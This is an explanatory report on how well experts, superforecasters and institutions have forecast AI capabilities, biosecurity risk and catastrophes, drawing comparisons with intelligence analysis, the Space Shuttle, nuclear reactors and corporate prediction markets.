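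If the Clay Institute recognises the proof by 2030, Mayland's Brier score on that question will be 0.36 and the median expert's 0.63. If recognition takes until 2031, the scores will be 0.16 and 0.04, and the median expert's will be better. The ranking would then depend on how quickly the institute recognises the proof rather than on who better understood what AI could do. Some experts may have given low figures because of the institute's procedure, as Mayland suggested, so a 20% forecast is not clear evidence that they doubted AI's mathematical ability.

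### A risk estimate that depended on a test

Experts on biological weapons have made the same kind of error about timing, on a question about catastrophic risk. The annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% in the earlier examples come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how the estimate would change if language models reached certain levels of ability.

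For several of these abilities, the median expert's estimate of the annual risk rose about fivefold. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.5% if a model could do that. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect a model to reach that level until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

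An expert who said 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the condition could have given the condition a probability of at most 20%, by the rule that limits how far a signpost can raise an estimate. This is only a rough check, because the two medians may come from different people. An expert who then learned only that a model had already passed the test should have moved from 0.3% to 1.5%.

That change would matter to a developer or regulator because it would turn a release into a pause in the earlier example, where a pause was worthwhile above a risk of 0.4%. The same experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

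So far, researchers can score only the forecast of when models would pass the test. If 2028 ended without incident, that would barely help them choose between the estimates of 0.3% and 1.5%.

### The trial with novices

Forecasters made the opposite error about how much language models would help people in a laboratory, which is a different ability from passing a written test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, and the main measure was how many completed three core tasks.

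Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians:

| | Success with internet only | Success with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
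| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts were less accurate than the superforecasters and more accurate than the virologists. Each group had so few forecasters that the differences were not statistically significant, but the order was the same in more than three quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from their data. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the largest errors, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

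Bad luck is very unlikely to explain why so few people succeeded with the models. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. If it had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, the chance would have been about 0.4%.

The trial is much less informative about how much the models multiplied people's chances of success. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts of 12% and 27% imply a factor of about 2.3, which is inside that range, and the virologists' figures imply a factor of 1.3. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated a factor of 1.4 for a typical task, also with a wide interval. The virologists were the worst at predicting how many novices would succeed, but their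 forecast of the models' relative effect may have been the closest.

In absolute terms, the forecasts were clearly too high. The median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial found a loss of 1.4 points, with a rough 95% interval from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 6.

Participants with access to the models did tend to get further through the intermediate steps. In a commentary for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the trial warns that it may underestimate what the models could do in the real world, since many participants may have been slow to learn how to use them. About 40% never uploaded an image, for example, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. The models also date from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

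Language models helped novices much more on computer-based tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Anyone who had extrapolated from those tests to the laboratory would have overestimated the effect, as most of the forecasters did.

### How the trial changed estimates of an outbreak

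The same forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median before the trial's results was 0.3%. This is odd because the experts in the earlier study had said that a model matching the virologists on the test would raise the risk to 1.5%. A model had already done so when the institute ran the new survey, after August 2025, and the new question covered a slightly wider range of outbreaks.

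The second panel had different members, some of whom may not have known about the test result or may have thought it unimportant. Or people may exaggerate the effect of a condition when asked to imagine it, and react less when it comes true. If so, a developer that plans its response to a new capability around experts' conditional forecasts should ask the experts again once a model has the capability.

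Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A one-third drop is a fairly small response to such a large surprise, but an outbreak depends on many things the trial didn't measure, including whether anyone wants to cause one.

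Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial with 2026 models in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate of the outbreak risk in that case was 0.7%. Yet before the real trial, the panel had expected 27% of people to succeed with models and had put the risk at 0.3%. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a jump from 5% to 25% in one year would suggest that models were improving very fast, but that does not clearly justify more than doubling the risk.

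The median forecast for a real repeat was a 7% success rate with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts allow for very little progress in five years. The panel had just been too optimistic about one trial and may have overcorrected.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can misjudge AI's effect even on their own work. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points on average, so they believed it had made them roughly 20% faster.

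The developers were judging tasks they had already done, which ought to be easier than forecasting, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks makes a trial underestimate the benefit, so METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but can't say by how much. This problem will get worse as the tools improve, because fewer people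 will agree to work without them.

Surveys avoid that problem, but they rely on people's estimates of their own gains, which the first trial showed can be wrong. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed. Their median estimates for the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

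The size of this effect matters for judging how close AI is to automating AI research. Anthropic has asked its own staff similar questions about their productivity. Their answers may be right, but being close to the work doesn't guarantee that they are.

### Benchmark scores and practical effects

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 forecasters about what would happen in 2025, asking them about both AI benchmarks and practical effects. Most had some experience in AI, generally five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

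| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
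| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than the participants in the 2022 tournament. But they were forecasting only a year ahead and already expected fast progress, so the comparison does not show that they were more skilful. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate over that year than those who expected them later. In the tournament, too, people with differing long-run views were about equally accurate in the short run.

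The forecasters' largest error on a benchmark was on Cybench. Some had not extended the existing trend. Others were forecasting lower scores because the question was about published results, and they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

The same issue arose with OpenAI's own risk ratings, which the survey used as a measure of danger. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. Many forecasters had doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Their doubt looks like the reverse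 of the error about the novice trial, but the ratings question resolved on OpenAI's judgement of its own model, while the trial question resolved on how many people finished a set of tasks.

Forecasters underestimated revenue, which is the clearest exception to the idea that people overestimate AI's practical effects. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. If they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, the top of the range that many of them used, they would have predicted $19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

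Forecasters have often underestimated AI's benchmark scores, but their errors about its practical effects have gone in both directions. They overestimated how much AI would help in the novice trial and the developers' trial, and underestimated its sales. Both trials tested models from the first half or middle of 2025, so some of the benefits forecasters expected may still appear with later models.

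An estimate of catastrophic risk depends on when a model will gain an ability and how much harm that ability will make possible. The biosecurity experts' prediction for the virology test was at least five years too late, so their 0.3% was too low by their own reasoning. But the novice trial suggests that models with high scores helped beginners less than most forecasters expected, so the experts' 1.5% may have been too high. These errors push the overall estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

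## How well calibrated other high-stakes institutions have been

Forecasts about AI have had only a few years to prove right or wrong. Intelligence agencies, large companies and the engineers of dangerous machines have much longer track records. Some of these are very good, but in other cases the risk was more than a thousand times higher than officials believed.

### Intelligence analysts and security officials

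One of the best records comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from reports that 15 government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. One analyst, for example, gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The analysts recorded their probabilities in internal versions of the reports, and two outside specialists later judged what had happened.

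The average Brier score was 0.074. This equals a base-rate uncertainty of 0.240, minus a discrimination of 0.182, plus a calibration error of 0.016, so the forecasts accounted for about three quarters of the variation in outcomes. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence, since they were right about 8 percentage points more often than their probabilities implied. They were most cautious about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers.

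These figures leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, because their wording was too vague to tell whether they had come true, as well as forecasts that used words like "could" or "might" without a number. When Mandel and Barnes recalculated the score with each group included, it rose only to 0.090 and 0.097 respectively. The first recalculation is a generous test, because they scored unclear outcomes as a quarter, half or three quarters true. Even a completely confident forecast on the wrong side could therefore receive a penalty of at most about 0.56, instead of 1.

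They also tried to correct the underconfidence by making every forecast more extreme. Their simplest correction changed 75% to 90%, 90% to 100% and 10% to zero, and it cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Like the extremizing formula described earlier, this correction would be unsafe to apply to forecasts of small risks of catastrophe.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found severe overconfidence in a much larger group: 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 countries that belong to NATO or work with it. They took surveys at four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each person estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

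When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time, and when they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The officials were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online who took one of the same surveys.

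Most of these officials had never received scores for their judgements. Friedman gave a randomly chosen group a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. That group's average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). The improvement came almost entirely from giving less extreme answers. It was a useful gain from a short explanation, but the group still scored worse than if they had always said 50%.

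The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were shown was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%, instead of about 100%. An AI developer that asks reviewers how likely it is that a model is safe might therefore get a more reassuring answer than one that asks how likely it is to be dangerous. A developer could ask half of its reviewers one version and half the other, then compare the results.

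### Why the two studies disagree

The Canadian analysts were specialists writing about their own region. They usually consulted other experts, and their managers reviewed each forecast. Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone, and he describes the results as a measure of their intuition. He suggests that an organisation's procedures may check its members' natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it. Mandel and Barnes point out that the analysts had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and policymakers, who would remember a confident mistake.

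Analysts who had no idea what would happen could also avoid being scored by leaving the subject out or writing that something "might" happen. But Friedman's officials had to give a probability for every statement on a list he had written.

Question difficulty probably matters less than it seems. People are usually more overconfident about hard questions, and Friedman's questions were clearly hard for the people answering them. But the Canadian analysts were more *under*confident about harder questions. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence, but no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

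Review and the choice of questions are both plausible explanations, and these studies can't separate them. An agency could separate them by having its analysts answer a fixed list of questions on their own, then again after their managers had challenged the answers.

Smaller American studies have had mixed results. Friedman describes Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, which were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. In another, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared intelligence reports with a prediction market. The 99 forecasts they took from analysts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. Such studies are rare because most intelligence organisations do not track their own accuracy (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*). Friedman says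 American agencies have traditionally resisted proposals to do so because the results could expose analysts to too much criticism.

### Political experts

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of 284 political experts over about two decades, is the best-known evidence that experts forecast badly. Mandel and Barnes compare its results with those of the Canadian analysts they studied. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, and even the best of them accounted for only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts. Their typical calibration error was about 17 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for the analysts. They did better than undergraduates but far worse than the more sophisticated statistical models he tested. His best forecasters were "foxes", who draw on many ideas, rather than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea.

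Tetlock's more experienced experts forecast no better than his less experienced ones, while senior Canadian analysts were better than junior ones at telling likely events from unlikely ones. This may be because Tetlock's experts knew he would analyse their forecasts anonymously and in bulk, so a bad forecast had no consequences for them. But Tetlock, like Friedman, chose his own questions, so this comparison has the same weakness as the last one.

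### Company finance chiefs

Executives can be badly overconfident even when they see the actual result every year. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns over ten years. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges did. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the forecasts, the ranges would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of returns.

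This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because thousands of executives were forecasting the same few market returns. Ten years contain only ten separate one-year returns, and a crash in one of them would make almost everyone wrong at once. But even if we count this as ten observations, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 0.6% chance of being right four times or fewer.

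The overconfidence was worst when markets were most uncertain, although executives lowered the bottom of their ranges at those times. Executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts and found that they widened their ranges after a miss, but still left them far too narrow. The finance chiefs' central forecasts were not too high or too low on average, so their mistake was overestimating how much they knew.

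### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is an unusually clear test because people within NASA gave very different figures for the same risk. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

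NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, or about 1 in 68. That record is about 260,000 times as probable under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. An earlier section showed that it could take centuries to tell an estimate of 0.3% a year from one of 1.5%, but a thousandfold error can show up quickly. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and if the managers had been right, the chance of losing any shuttle by then would have been 0.025%.

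The managers reached their figure without counting failures, although NASA's safety officer for launches had found 121 in nearly 2,900 rocket flights. Officials replied that those rockets had no crew, and that the shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried one. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying "Statistics don't count for anything", and argues that this attitude contributed to the accident.

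Engineers disagreed too. For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman reports these estimates of the chance of failure:

- 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer
- 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre
- 1 in 100,000 from NASA's managers
- 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent engineer who consulted for NASA

NASA had warnings before the Challenger accident, because hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. The damage should have made officials less confident, but their confidence grew with each safe return.

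Even the engineers may have been much too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's final risk model and 30 years of experience to estimate what the risk had been at earlier points. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that estimate as 1 in 12 for the first flight. At that risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only about 12%, so NASA had been lucky and mistook its luck for evidence of safety. The 1 in 12 figure comes from a model that analysts finished after both accidents, so it may be too high.

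Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell sharply only after accidents revealed them. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, which led to more debris hitting the shuttle.

They also estimate how much risk came from dangers that analysts did not know about or had underestimated. Just before the Challenger flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown. The ratio was about ten for early Soviet rockets of the Soyuz family and about three for the American Atlas. It was about one for the Delta rocket, because its designers had started with an older rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The total risk typically halved after about 40 flights.

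The same problem affects new rockets generally. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely explain that risk models usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have removed many of the faults. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding blame much of the optimism about the shuttle on models that covered faulty hardware but left out human mistakes. A launch of another rocket failed after someone typed a zero instead of a one in the flight software and several checks missed it.

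### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by listing the combinations of failures that could cause one and multiplying the probabilities. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that General Electric calculated in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic failure each year. The company assumed that three major systems would each fail once in 100 years, and that the failures were independent.

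The 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima plant shows why that assumption is dangerous. A tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 85 billion.

How wrong the predictions were overall depends on which accidents we count. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full analysis of this kind, put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor operates. Benjamin and colleagues compare this with the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists the same three as the only significant accidents. Raju adds partial meltdowns at two French reactors and one in East Germany, and counts Fukushima as three accidents because three reactors melted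 down.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | about 15,000 | 5,000 |
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | over 18,500 | about 6,200 |

If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%, which is suspicious but could be bad luck. The chance of six or more would be about 1 in 7,000, which is very unlikely to be luck. So how we judge the study depends largely on whether small, partial meltdowns count as the kind of accident covered by its prediction.

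Raju is right to count Fukushima as three meltdowns when calculating the rate per reactor, since all three reactors also count towards the years of operation. But one tsunami caused all three, so they provide only about as much evidence as a single accident.

The choice of reactors to compare is also debatable. The Reactor Safety Study was about American reactors, and only one of the eight accidents, Three Mile Island, happened in the United States. Raju mainly criticizes the makers of newer designs, who claim accident rates between about 1 in 1.4 million and 1 in 10 million. At the higher rate, we would expect about 0.01 accidents in the whole history of nuclear power. Raju concludes that the claims can't be right, even if safety has improved a great deal. However, none of the eight accidents happened in those designs, so the accidents are evidence against the method of prediction more than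 against those reactors. Raju also cites the debate over liability to argue that the industry itself does not trust such low figures when its own money is at stake.

American nuclear regulators defend probabilistic risk assessment but rely on it less than its critics suggest. In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that it did not regard the Reactor Safety Study's overall risk figures as reliable. After Fukushima, critics again compared predictions with worldwide accident rates. A commissioner thought that comparison was oversimplified and started the project behind *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, which Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote for the commission. They stress that reactors differ greatly and that the commission never bases a decision on these calculations alone.

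### Companies that bet on their own plans

In a corporate prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if, for example, a product launches on time, and the price serves as a probability. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a 25% lower mean squared error than the company expert's. The comparison covered only six models over 13 weeks, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Prices at Google and Koch were fairly well calibrated.

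Ford's market for predicting which new features would appeal to customers was much too optimistic. Google's markets also overestimated the chance of good news for the company. People working on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success, but they made only about 10% of the trades. Experienced traders made money by betting against the optimism, and the bias at Google had disappeared by the end of the period studied. The markets needed only small rewards. Google's prizes came to between $25 and $100 per active trader each quarter, and Koch offered its best traders publicity but no money.

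Managers sometimes acted on the results of their companies' prediction markets. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive, and employees bet heavily that it would fail again. A manager changed the plan for the job, and the company filled it that quarter. Ford decided against a built-in vacuum cleaner and its own bicycle carrier partly because of its prediction market.

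Google's first prediction market was accurate but still closed in 2011. Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* explains that its founders saw it mainly as a test for a public product. American gambling law was an obstacle to that product, and an effort to win over the regulator failed after the financial crisis.

Schwarz started a second one in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had used it by late 2022, but few managers would pay for it. The people who planned computer supply for Google's data centres mostly accepted that it would improve their forecasts, but cared more about having a process that many teams could follow and adjust. Earlier, at the self-driving car company Waymo, Schwarz had shown forecasts of safety measures to a vice-president. The vice-president agreed that the forecasts would spread information between divisions, but said his division wanted the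 opposite.

The market's questions could also be the wrong ones. In 2022 Google's employees were forecasting their own company's progress on language models when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schwarz concluded that executives would have found forecasts about competitors more useful.

### The conditions that go with good calibration

These forecasters differed greatly in what they learned about their own accuracy.

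| Forecasters | Feedback or review | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts | No regular scores, but managers reviewed each forecast | Good, somewhat underconfident |
| Security officials | Usually none | Very overconfident |
| Finance chiefs | The market's return each year | Very overconfident |
| Shuttle managers | The result of each flight, with any damage | Risk understated about 1,500-fold |
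| Google's traders | Results, winnings and rankings each quarter | Fairly good, with an optimism that faded |

Seeing the results was clearly not enough for good calibration, since the finance chiefs and the shuttle managers both saw theirs. Forecasters seem to do better when they also have something to lose by being overconfident, such as money, a place in the rankings or the respect of a sceptical manager. Mandel and Barnes note that weather forecasters and bridge players are very well calibrated, while doctors may be overconfident, perhaps because they seldom question a forecast if the patient recovers. The link with having something to lose is only a pattern across very different groups. The one randomised comparison among them tested Friedman's two-minute explanation, which had a modest effect.

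AI risk assessment has some of these conditions. METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence and criticised it, much as a sceptical manager might. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment after security incidents in 2026, whereas NASA's managers had treated the eroded seals as proof of a safety margin. According to Schwarz, an Anthropic employee announced in 2024 that the company had set up an internal prediction market aimed at its decision-makers. Anthropic could use such a market for questions that resolve within weeks, such as how many attempts to get around a safeguard will succeed, although secrecy may limit who can take part.

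Developers lack other conditions too. They usually rate catastrophic risk in words, which nobody can score, and no catastrophe has occurred to compare with the ratings. Their incentives also differ from those of the Canadian analysts, who had reason to fear sounding too sure. A developer's staff judge their own company's product, and a low rating helps get it released, so their position is closer to that of NASA's managers.

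Developers also replace their models every few months. The shuttle's risk fell as engineers found and fixed faults in a single design over 30 years, and rockets typically needed about 40 flights to halve their risk. Heavy use can expose a new model's common faults within days, but rare and dangerous ones may still be undiscovered when its successor arrives. If the successor works in much the same way, what engineers learned from the old model may carry over, as lessons from the Delta rocket's predecessor did. If it has new abilities, the early record of the Soyuz family may be a better guide. In that early period, the real risk was about ten times what analysts could have known.

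## Surveys and models that estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0.3% to more than 60%. Much of that gap arises because people answered different questions, but people who answered the same question have also disagreed widely.

### The published estimates

The highest recent figures for the near future come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might do by late 2030.

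An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate of the chance of such an outcome was at least 10% if companies and governments added no new safeguards. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

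In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about the chance of a catastrophe in which AI directly kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The median expert put it at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The same survey asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, while superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%.

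In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline.

Prominent individuals usually define the event less carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a 25% estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. But Amodei, speaking at an Axios event in September 2025, was talking about things going very badly, which could include outcomes other than extinction. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has said "more than 10%", which gives only a lower limit. Neither statement could be resolved as a forecasting question.

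| Event | Deadline | Respondents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm, from one type of risk | 2030 | MIT Delphi experts | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP experts | Median 62% |
| Death of more than 10% of people | 2030 | LEAP experts | Median 0.3% |
| Death of more than 10% of people | 2050 | LEAP experts | Median 2% |
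| Death of more than 10% of people | 2100 | LEAP experts | Median 5% |
| Human extinction | 2100 | 2022 superforecasters | Median 0.38% |
| Human extinction | 2100 | 2022 AI experts | Median 3% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Things going very badly | None | Dario Amodei | 25% |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The choice of event alone can change an estimate about thirtyfold. In the same weeks, the same LEAP experts put the chance of the smaller disaster by 2050 at 62% and the chance of the larger one by that year at 2%.

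This explains most of the apparent conflict between LEAP and the MIT study. LEAP's experts thought that if the smaller disaster happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% gives a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, which is within the MIT experts' range for their leading risks. The figure is rough because it multiplies two medians. Losses of $100 billion would meet either threshold, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody.

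Ordinary crime might even be enough if an expert added up losses over all five years. LEAP's median expert expects Americans to report cybercrime losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. At that rate, losses from 2026 to 2029 would total about $130 billion, though AI would cause only part of them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on financial harm because it was easiest to quantify. They also note that their levels are not equivalent, since a lasting global dictatorship may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

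The MIT figures also cover separate types of risk, and no one was asked to estimate a total. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the largest single figure, 21.5%. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The true figure depends on how much the risks overlap, and they overlap a lot. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

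These estimates also depend on assumptions about AI progress. LEAP's median expert puts the chance of the larger catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts who agree about how dangerous a given level of AI would be could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of five or more because they expect AI to improve at different speeds.

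Estimates can also depend on whether a survey reports the mean or the median. The AI researchers' mean was more than three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. The MIT study reports means and LEAP reports medians, which probably widens the gap between their estimates.

Even so, a lot of real disagreement remains. In the 2022 tournament, everyone answered the same extinction question after months of discussion, and the AI experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Among the AI experts themselves, a quarter said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

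Who takes part can also shift an average. The MIT researchers invited 826 people through their own database and other participants' suggestions, and 20% of those completed the survey. Others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues warn that such volunteers may be more worried than experts in general, and that each rated the areas of risk in which they specialised. The researchers also chose people for their knowledge of AI risk, not their track records, so the panel's calibration is unknown.

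### Forecasts made by AI

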